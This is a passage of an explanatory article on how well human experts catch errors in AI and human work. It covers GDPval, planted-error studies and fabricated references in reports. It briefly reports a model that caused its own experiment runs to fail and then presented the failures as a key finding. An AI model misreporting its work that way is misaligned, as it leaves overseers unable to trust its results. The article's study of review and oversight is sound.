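# Human grading of AI work: missed errors and what they do to measured quality and productivity

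## What does it mean to grade AI work against a quality bar?

Human grading of AI work means having people judge whether what an AI system has produced is good enough. The graders are usually professionals in the relevant trade. An accountant might grade a reconciliation, for example, and a nurse might grade a care plan. Researchers use these grades to compare AI systems with human workers, and employers rely on the same kind of judgement when someone checks an AI's draft before it goes out. The deliverable is the finished piece of work being graded, such as a report, a spreadsheet, a proof or a code change. The quality bar is the standard a deliverable must meet before anyone accepts it for use. An employer, a client or the designers of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) may set the bar.

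Two often-quoted measures depend on these verdicts. One is the win rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's deliverable to a human professional's. The other is the estimated time AI saves, which depends on how often reviewers find its work usable. If graders miss errors, both measures are inaccurate, and it isn't obvious by how much or even in which direction.

### Work without an answer key

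Many AI tests don't need human graders. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a computer can run a set of checks on a program. Computers can seldom grade professional work this way. Two good market reports written to the same brief may have almost no sentences in common, and there is no list of correct sentences to compare them with.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to measure AI on work of this kind. Its main measure is comparison by human experts, because the researchers found the tasks too complex to grade automatically. They note that experts weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. The researchers also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human graders nearly as often as human graders agreed with each other. But they excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from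 automated grading because those tasks need internet access or programming languages other than Python, and they do not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also had people do all the grading in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects such as 3D animation, architecture and data analysis. To judge one of these projects, an evaluator has to open many kinds of file and sometimes learn part of the job first, which they considered beyond the automated graders of the time.

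### How GDPval works

OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in those sectors. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and fourteen on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five per occupation. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

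Each *GDPval* task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a human expert made in response. In one task, reproduced on a conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a procedure for booking members' lodging, using one document that lists the steps and another that contains screenshots. The result should be an easy-to-follow, professionally branded PDF that the concierge team will use as its official reference. A grader has to judge how the document looks and also check that the steps are in the right order, which can't be judged from its appearance.

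OpenAI recruited additional professionals from the same occupations to grade the work. A grader receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request, and writes a justification. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes each pair's outcome as a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI sampled every model three times on each task and had three graders judge each sample, making nine comparisons per model on each task. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues add that staff monitored how long contributors took and that reviewers flagged low-effort submissions.

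This is careful by the standards of AI evaluation, but it has two weaknesses that its designers or its readers have pointed out. The first is the blinding. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. According to the paper, experts may therefore have been able to guess where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognises the AI's work may be biased for or against it.

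The other is how the graders spend their hour. Brand and Burnham (2026) write in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that very little is known about this. They could not tell what, if anything, leads GDPval's experts to judge as a paying customer would rather than by superficial characteristics. An hour is enough to read most reports closely, but usually not enough to redo one that took somebody seven hours.

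### Comparison, rubric, acceptance

In GDPval's blind comparison, a win means only that one grader preferred the AI's deliverable to one professional's. Both deliverables might meet the quality bar, or neither might. For *GDPval*, OpenAI also asked other experts to rate how bad the deliverables were when its model GPT-5 had lost to the human. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work. Roughly 29% of the ratings were for work that was unfit for use, or worse. AI work that loses the comparison therefore often meets the bar, and work that wins can fall short of it if the human's deliverable was poor or had an error that nobody noticed. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses GDPval's expert deliverables as reference points "without assuming they are error-free", which seems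 right.

A rubric breaks the quality bar into separate items, and the grader marks each one as met or not. This works best when the items are factual. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, an AI model marks the items, which Brand and Burnham find reasonable because the items are fairly objective. The total score is harder to interpret. Epoch AI turned the standard it expects of its own employees into rubric items and tested AI systems on its everyday tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failed task because Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if a human had submitted it. The group repeated the exercise a few weeks later with newer systems, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable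 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

Rubrics have another weakness, which matters more for missed errors. The writer lists what the work should contain and can include only the mistakes they anticipate. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards, especially in design work.

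Mazeika and colleagues instead adopted a form of accept or reject. The evaluator reads the brief and input files, looks at the freelancer's original deliverable, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The evaluator can reject it, accept it as being as good as the freelancer's, or accept it as better, and must justify the choice in writing within a fixed time per project. Of the three methods, this comes closest to how a workplace applies a quality bar. They recommend it partly because evaluators can "quickly identify major issues", but a method suited to finding major issues quickly may miss small, consequential ones. The freelancer's deliverable also serves as the gold standard, although nobody judges whether the client should have accepted it.

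### Subtle errors, visible faults and taste

Suppose a retailer asks for a sales forecast for 2026. The forecast it receives has clean charts, a sensible discussion of the market and a well-argued growth rate of 4%. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation starts from 2024 sales of $40 million instead of 2025 sales of $46 million. The forecast is therefore $41.6 million instead of $47.8 million, and the retailer orders too little stock. Nothing in the forecast looks odd, so a reviewer has to check the starting figure against the accounts for 2025 to find the mistake.

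A subtle error is a mistake that matters for the use of the work but that nobody can see without checking a source, a calculation or a step of reasoning. A visible fault is one that a reviewer notices on opening the deliverable, such as a missing file, a broken table or a chart with its labels cut off. The two differ in how much work it takes to see them, but visible faults can be just as serious (a forecast with no figures in it is useless). A grader's preference for a shorter summary or a warmer tone is a matter of taste rather than either kind of error, because no source or calculation could settle whether the grader is right.

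One of Epoch's tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Hong and colleagues point out that a flaw in the set-up caused the failures. Someone reading only the write-up would have seen a plausible result with a number attached. For another task, designing a graphic, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crammed with information that it failed to communicate, which a reader could tell at a glance.

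Developers can often remove visible faults easily. GPT-5 used to leave black squares in more than half of the PDFs it made for GDPval. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling it to render its files as images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and graders preferred its work more often than before. (The prompt was also meant to make the model check its work for correctness, so better appearance may not explain the whole gain.) As such faults disappear, graders have fewer easy clues to whether the rest of a deliverable is sound. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the newest models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. That is one experienced user's impression of one model. If it holds more widely, the faults left for graders to find are the harder ones.

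### Catch rate and false alarm rate

When a reviewer accepts or rejects a deliverable, four things can happen. The work has a flaw and the reviewer catches it, or the work has a flaw and the reviewer misses it. Or the work is sound, and the reviewer either passes it or wrongly rejects it. Here are invented counts for a reviewer who judges 100 deliverables, 40 of them flawed:

| | Flawed work | Sound work | Total |
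| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer rejects | 24 (flaw caught) | 6 (sound work rejected) | 30 |
| Reviewer accepts | 16 (flaw missed) | 54 (sound work passed) | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer identifies, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly marks as flawed, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The client receives the 70 deliverables that passed, of which 16, or 23%, are flawed.

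Some studies count errors instead of items, which can give very different results. A reviewer who finds one of the five errors in a report has caught the flawed item but only 20% of the errors. Counting by item also gives reviewers credit for rejecting flawed work for an unrelated reason. If a reviewer rejects the retailer's forecast because the charts are ugly, that counts as a catch in the table, even though the reviewer missed the wrong base year.

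Blind comparisons fit the table less well, because the grader never passes or fails either deliverable on its own. A grader who prefers deliverable A to deliverable B may have found an error in B, found no errors in either and liked A's layout, or found an error in A and thought it minor. Only the grader's written justification gives any evidence of which explanation is right.

In real grading, all anyone sees of the table is its right-hand column. The reviewer rejected 30 and accepted 70; how many of the 100 were flawed is the very thing nobody knows. If *p* is the share of flawed work, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

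share rejected = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With the counts above, the rejection rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. A reviewer with no false alarms would also reject 30 out of 100 if 30 were flawed and the reviewer caught them all, or if 75 were flawed and the reviewer caught 40% of them. The rejection rate gives one equation with three unknowns (the share of work that is flawed, the share of flawed work the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate), so more verdicts of the same kind would not determine them.

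To find out why models lost in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had a model sort the graders' written justifications into types of failure. Factual errors came to between 2.2% and 3.4% of samples, depending on the model, and the paper concludes that such errors are relatively rare. But these percentages include only errors that a grader noticed and thought worth giving as a reason. A grader who overlooked the wrong base year would have written nothing about it, so the forecast would have counted as free of factual errors. The true rate could be close to 3% or several times higher. The breakdown also covers only the models' deliverables, so there is no matching figure for the human professionals, whose errors graders could miss just as easily.

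To measure a catch rate, someone has to know about the errors independently of the reviewer. Researchers can put known mistakes into the work beforehand and count how many the reviewer reports, or they can use a more thorough method to recheck work that has already passed, though that method may also miss some errors.

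## How many planted errors do expert reviewers catch?

In a planted-error experiment, researchers usually start with work that has already passed some check, such as a paper that a journal has accepted. They add a few errors, perhaps by changing a formula or deleting a warning, and keep a list of them. Reviewers then receive the altered work, ideally with their usual instructions and mixed in with sound work. Finally, the researchers check which of the listed errors each review mentions.

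Planting errors measures the catch rate more directly than any other method, because researchers know how many errors there were to find. They also choose what share of the work is flawed, which is unknown in ordinary grading, and can calculate the catch rate from the flawed items and the false alarm rate from the sound ones.

The method can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors remain. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) credits Mills with developing this technique for computer programs in 1972. Suppose a tester finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 9 genuine errors. The method's main weakness is that it assumes genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Under that assumption, the 9 are also 60% of the total, so the program had about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 genuine errors, of which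 6 remain.

### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) ran an experiment that closely resembles how people use AI at work. They showed 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typo in the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

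PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians caught about 33% of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and each of the other 19 sent at least one faulty reply. Neither account of the study mentions a time limit.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. At least 65% left each error in, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without fixing the error. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who edit AI drafts are checking them properly. In a survey after the task, 75% of the physicians said that the drafts were safe to use.

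The researchers counted an error as caught only if the physician's edits removed it, so a physician who noticed the misspelt medication but decided that the patient would understand anyway was counted as having missed it. This could overstate how many physicians missed the typo, but it's hard to believe that anyone noticed the ketoacidosis error and left it uncorrected.

### Experts checking an AI grader

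In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people checking an AI's grades. The AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience. The raters first watched 12 videos and scored each on ten points without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

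Before the second round, the researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but didn't say that any scores had been tampered with. The raters caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors, counting an agreement mark of 1 or 2 as a catch. They also gave such low marks to 10% of the AI's correct scores (the false alarm rate).

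The raters caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. On a five-point scale, a four-point error means the researchers had replaced the lowest score with the highest, or the reverse, and the raters still missed 45% of these errors.

The experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be in ordinary work. The raters had already watched each video and scored it themselves. The researchers also dropped planted errors if the experts' own scores showed no clear consensus, or if spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. However, they used a strict cut-off for counting an error as caught. The average agreement with a planted score was 2.73, close to the middle of the scale, so some of the misses probably came from raters who had doubts but marked a 3.

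Raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing an AI score with a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct one. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without revising anything. Keeping your own score is a sensible response to a bad suggestion, so someone who saw only the final scores couldn't tell who had noticed the error.

If reviewers with EduPanel's catch rate and false alarm rate checked 100 deliverables, 20 of them flawed, they would reject about 9 of the flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so nearly half of their rejections would be mistakes. They would accept the other 83, including 11 flawed ones. The share of flawed work would therefore fall from 20% before review to about 13% of the accepted work.

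*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong advice. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks). The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures may understate how often the radiologists caught a wrong suggestion, because they could reject it and then choose another wrong category. But they suggest that the wrong advice itself caused many of the misses, since the same radiologists did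 well when the suggestions were correct.

### Journal reviewers and human-made papers

People also miss most planted errors in work unrelated to AI. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, began testing its own reviewers in the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses, or about 25%. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, reports in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

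A second, larger *BMJ* experiment gave much the same result. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Training some of them after the first paper made little difference. The reviewers weren't rushing. Those with training spent an average of 117 minutes on a review and those without it 109, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

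Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected to how the *BMJ* counted the errors reviewers caught. She had been a reviewer in the eight-error experiment without knowing it. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to go through it more closely. The journal never asked her to. She thinks many reviewers would "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to their day job.

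Some reviewers may have listed few errors because they stopped once they had enough to reject the paper. A reviewer who rejects a paper because of two fatal flaws has protected the journal's readers, even if they caught only 25% of the errors. For an editor who only needs to accept or reject, the share of reviewers who recognise that the paper is flawed matters more than the share of errors they list. But Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers who were willing to see the paper published found fewer errors than those who rejected it, and these reviewers had no reason to stop after the first few flaws. The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can invalidate its result. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, against less than 40% of those who didn't.

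### Accountants and spreadsheets

Reviewers have done better with spreadsheets. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave 13 professionals, eight of them accountants, a small financial model with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors, while 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. The professionals had no time limit and took 28 minutes on average.

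The professionals knew they were looking for errors, and their instructions spelled out some of the rules the data had to follow, such as which employees could receive overtime pay. A reviewer at work usually has neither advantage. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected and found that people who looked at more cells corrected more errors (the number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation between people). Reviewers may therefore miss some errors because they never looked at them, rather than because they looked and failed to understand them.

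The measured catch rate can depend heavily on whether reviewers have to fix an error or only notice it. In one planted error, a formula took its figure from the wrong cell of another worksheet. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, and six more noticed it but made a correction that was also wrong. The catch rate for this error is 85% if noticing is enough and 38% if the reviewer has to fix it.

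In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Raymond Panko (2016) of the University of Hawaii counts nine other experiments, with over 1,000 participants in total and an average catch rate of 60%. In one of his own, described in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to keep them from rushing. They caught 63%. More experienced people don't always do better. Aurigemma and Panko report an experiment by Anderson (2004) in which 65 people who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience caught only 37% of 15 planted errors.

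The figures for programmers are lower and less settled. Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono (1997) in which individuals caught 23% of the errors planted in code. Panko's 2016 overview gives 20% to 40% as the usual range for one person inspecting code alone, while his 2010 paper with Aurigemma gives 40% to 60%, so by either estimate at least 40% of errors are usually missed.

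### Transcripts that people corrected well

Human review can remove most errors when the reviewer has something reliable to check against. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined notes produced from doctors' dictation by speech-recognition software and professional transcriptionists. After human review, the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in healthcare.

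If the reviewers added no new errors, they removed every significant error from about 88% of the notes that needed correcting. That is better than any result with planted errors, and the errors here were made by the software itself. The measure is also strict, since a note with two significant errors counts only if both are removed.

The transcriptionists' job was different from the other reviewers', though. Their whole task was to correct the text, and they could check it against the dictation. A misheard word also often looks odd on the page. The physicians in Biro's experiment had no correct reply to compare with the draft, so they had to notice that something was missing from a fluent paragraph and supply it from their own knowledge. Most professional work that people grade against a quality bar is closer to the physicians' task. Even with the transcripts, about one note in 13 still had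 an error that mattered clinically.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

A catch rate for planted errors is a poor guide to real work if the planted errors are easier or harder to find than the ones people and AI systems make. Aurigemma and Panko say realistic errors are hard to plant because people tend to choose errors that are simple to define, and may never think of some kinds that occur naturally. They cite work on software in which planted errors gave good estimates of how many easy errors remained in a program but poor estimates of how many difficult ones remained.

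They also tested directly how many natural errors people catch. Business students had built spreadsheets from a written description of a company. The task had a single right answer, so the researchers could identify the students' mistakes. They took 44 of these spreadsheets, containing 97 errors in total, and gave one each to 44 other students, who didn't know whether theirs had any errors. The students found 54 of the 97, or 56%. This is close to the usual result for planted errors, and it is the best evidence that planting errors gives roughly the right detection rate for people.

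Software, however, did far worse on the natural errors than on planted ones. In an earlier experiment, the two best checking programs had flagged 80% and 84% of the planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko tried two checking programs on the natural errors, and these usefully flagged about 0.5%. The comparison is imperfect because they used different programs, and only some of the programs' functions. Still, a gap of that size suggests that the planted errors were of a different kind. Most of the natural errors were mistakes in the student's plan for the calculation rather than slips in typing it. Human inspectors found only 48% of the planning mistakes, against 69% of the slips. Researchers who plant mainly slips will therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

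EduPanel contains a small example of this. The narrator of one video places DNA copying in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, an error that nobody had planted. The AI system flagged it, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. If the error had been a candidate for planting, the researchers' screening might well have excluded it, because the video alone doesn't reveal the mistake. By comparison, the raters caught 44% of the errors that they could check from the video.

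People may also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. They might check more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because no patient will receive the reply. Godlee's experiment is the only one here that tested this. One of its five groups didn't know about the study and received the paper in the journal's usual way. Its members did not do significantly better or worse than the others. This is reassuring about peer review, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with real patients, or the accountants without instructions to look for errors.

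A small sample of errors can make a catch rate misleading even when there are many reviewers, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. In Anderson's study, the share of the 65 participants who caught a given error ranged from 2% to 58%. With the same people and spreadsheet, the average would have been 8% if he had planted only the four hardest errors and 57% if he had planted only the four easiest. Biro and colleagues used four flawed drafts. Testing 200 physicians instead of 20 would have given a more precise catch rate for those drafts, but would hardly have improved the estimate of how many errors physicians miss in general.

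### The range of catch rates

These are the main results, from lowest to highest. The second column gives the number of errors per reviewer, except where it gives a total.

| Reviewers | Errors | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers inspecting code alone (Johnson and Tjahjono, in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*) | Planted | Finding the error | 23% |
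| 221 journal reviewers (Godlee and colleagues) | 8 planted | Comment in the review | 25% |
| 607 journal reviewers (Schroter and colleagues) | 9 major, planted, in each of 3 papers | Mention in the review | 29% to 33% |
| 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project) | 4 flawed drafts among 18 | Error gone from the reply sent | About 33% |
| 65 experienced spreadsheet users (Anderson, in Aurigemma and Panko) | 15 planted | Finding the error | 37% |
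| 12 raters with teaching experience (Dong and colleagues) | 26 planted | Low agreement with the AI's score | 44% |
| 44 students, one spreadsheet each (Aurigemma and Panko) | 97 natural, in total | Finding the error | 56% |
| 60 students (Panko) | 8 planted | Finding the error | 63% |
| 13 professionals, mostly accountants (Bishop and McDaid) | 42 planted | Correct repair | 72% |
| Reviewers of dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Natural | Note free of significant errors | About 88% of flawed notes |

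Professionals caught between about a quarter and just under three quarters of planted errors. The top of that range comes from people who knew they were looking for errors and had written rules to check against. The range of 25% to 45% is more relevant to someone judging whether a long document or a fluent AI draft is good enough. Only EduPanel reports a false alarm rate as well as a catch rate. None of the experiments had graders choose between two deliverables, as GDPval's graders do, so applying these figures to a win rate also requires assuming that graders check two pieces of work about as well as these reviewers checked one.

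## Which kinds of error get past reviewers?

Some errors are much harder to catch than others, as Anderson's spreadsheet experiment showed. One way to make sense of such differences is to sort errors by what a reviewer would have to do to find them:

| Kind of error | What the reviewer has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Omission | Work out what should be there and notice that it isn't |
| False fact or invented reference | Look it up |
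| Mismatch between what the text says was done and what was done | Compare the text with a record of the work |
| Wrong numbers that are consistent with each other | Trace a figure to its source, or recalculate it another way |
| Gap or unstated assumption in an argument | Rebuild the argument and test each step |
| Flaw in the method, reported as a finding | Examine the set-up and run part of the work again |

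Reviewers can catch a factual error by looking it up, for example by checking whether a cited paper exists. A reasoning error is harder to catch because every fact on the page may be true, and the reviewer has to redo part of the work to see that the conclusion doesn't follow. A wrong number is a factual error if someone copied an incorrect figure, and a reasoning error if they started from correct figures and calculated badly.

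### Omissions

When a deliverable leaves something out, the reviewer has no wrong sentence to notice. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, looked for omissions in AI drafts of discharge notes, which record an emergency visit for whoever treats the patient next. Six emergency physicians first wrote notes for 50 cases without AI drafts. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

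When the researchers audited the 50 drafts, they found six omissions and one invention. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written unaided for the six cases with omissions, 21 (58%) lacked the same item as the AI draft. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were minor rather than critical to safety. That may be right, but the figure could also be explained by physicians often forgetting something important. In the other 15 notes, the physician thought the item worth including.

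The audit compared the omissions only with the unaided notes, so it doesn't show how often reviewers caught them. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, a splint and dressing that the patient never received, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error is a very small sample, and these physicians had written up the same patient not long before, but a reviewer can at least see an invented treatment in the note and question it.

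O'Kane and colleagues also conclude that omissions may be especially hard to spot. They report that AI note-taking systems invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of these errors, 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions were major, meaning serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

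An invention is therefore more likely than an omission to be serious, but omissions may still do more harm in total because a transcript is usually much longer than the note. At those rates, if a consultation had 200 sentences and the note had 40 (hypothetical lengths), the note would have about 0.26 major inventions (40 × 1.47% × 44%) and about 1.2 major omissions (200 × 3.45% × 16.7%).

People also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems that nurses discussed aloud were missing from the written record. In direct comparisons, AI systems omitted less than clinicians did but invented more. If reviewers catch inventions more easily than omissions, they might catch a larger share of the AI's errors than of the clinicians', at least in this kind of work.

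### Invented references

A false fact that seems absurd to a specialist can look normal to other reviewers. O'Kane and colleagues describe a speech-recognition system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An invented reference is harder to spot by eye, because a made-up title in the right format looks like a real one.

The best-documented case involves invented references in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 of the papers the conference accepted in 2025. The software searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and the company's staff checked the ones it couldn't find. They published a list of 100 invented references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, counts 53 papers on the list, about 1% of those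 accepted. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper.

Ansari sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them. In 66, the authors, title and publication details were all made up. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for example by citing a real paper with two authors missing and a false one added. Four had a genuine identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real article could easily have taken that as confirmation. Ansari sorted the references alone, and some categories overlap, so the proportions are approximate.

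Two of the references were unfinished templates, one of which gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". Reviewers could see that this was wrong without looking it up, so they can't have missed every bad reference because it looked normal. They must have skipped that line of the reference list or decided that it wasn't worth mentioning.

NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations (content an AI has made up), according to a statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The conference added that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author might have given an AI a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted reference. The post's sarcastic title presents this reply as an admission that the field's papers aren't serious work. But the conference has a point about individual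 references, because a garbled reference to a real paper does much less damage than a claim with no source.

The list gives no catch rate for invented references, because it leaves out any that reviewers flagged and authors removed before publication. The number that got through also depends on the definition. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 has at least two references that are probably invented. Its count includes real works with badly wrong author lists, which may account for part of the difference. A looser definition would produce a much higher but less meaningful number. When *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined suspicious references in computing education papers by hand, most turned out to be mismatched records, legitimate variants or ordinary slips. Thirty references,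 in 14 papers, contained fabricated information.

Invented references have also reached medical journals. Researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 that were probably invented, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). One paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Companies that sell fraudulent papers may account for some of the rise. In one surgical paper, 60% of the 30 references the researchers checked were invented. Each invented reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

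A paying client can also miss fabricated sources. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 440,000 Australian dollar report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* lists three non-existent academic works, while BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* reports more than a dozen invented references. According to Accounting Times, Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem after finding fabricated material attributed to his colleagues. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund its final instalment.

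Similar accusations have followed elsewhere. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports that Accenture, another consultancy, was accused of publishing a paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

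### Work that nobody did

The splint in the discharge note is a false claim about an action. To catch it, a physician had to compare the note with the treatment the patient received, and the physicians in that experiment had the case records. A client reading a consultant's report often has nothing comparable. A client who reads that a team reviewed 40 contracts can't tell from that sentence whether the team opened all 40 or only four.

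A report can mislead readers about its method without making a false claim about it. Besides criticizing the Australian report's references, Rudge argued that nobody could trust its recommendations because they rested on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". Whether the analysis was flawed is open to dispute, but readers of the original version could not tell from the text that an AI had done some of the work.

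### Numbers that agree with each other

Reviewers often test figures by checking that the columns add up and that the text matches the tables. Neither check catches an error in a starting figure. Suppose a report on an organisation with 200 employees counts 20 of them twice. At $90,000 each, it puts the payroll at $19.8 million instead of $18 million, and the estimated saving from a 10% cut at $1.98 million instead of $1.8 million. A reviewer who repeats the arithmetic gets the same answers as the report. To find the mistake, they have to compare the number of employees with a staff list.

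A disputed report in New Zealand seems to have gone wrong in much this way. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that Deloitte's review of Wellington City Council's staffing double-counted staff and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. Mayor Andrew Little says an AI wrote "large chunks" of it. Cross's article doesn't establish how far these errors spread through the other figures, or whether an AI or a person introduced them, though the reviewer's task would be the same either way. Deloitte warned in the fine print that the report's assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions, which left the checking to the client.

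### Gaps in an argument

Suppose a market report finds that 30% of surveyed customers would buy a product, and concludes that 30% of the market will. The survey result and the size of the market may both be correct, in which case a reviewer who looks up every figure would find nothing wrong. But the conclusion follows only if the people surveyed resemble the rest of the market and people buy what they say they will.

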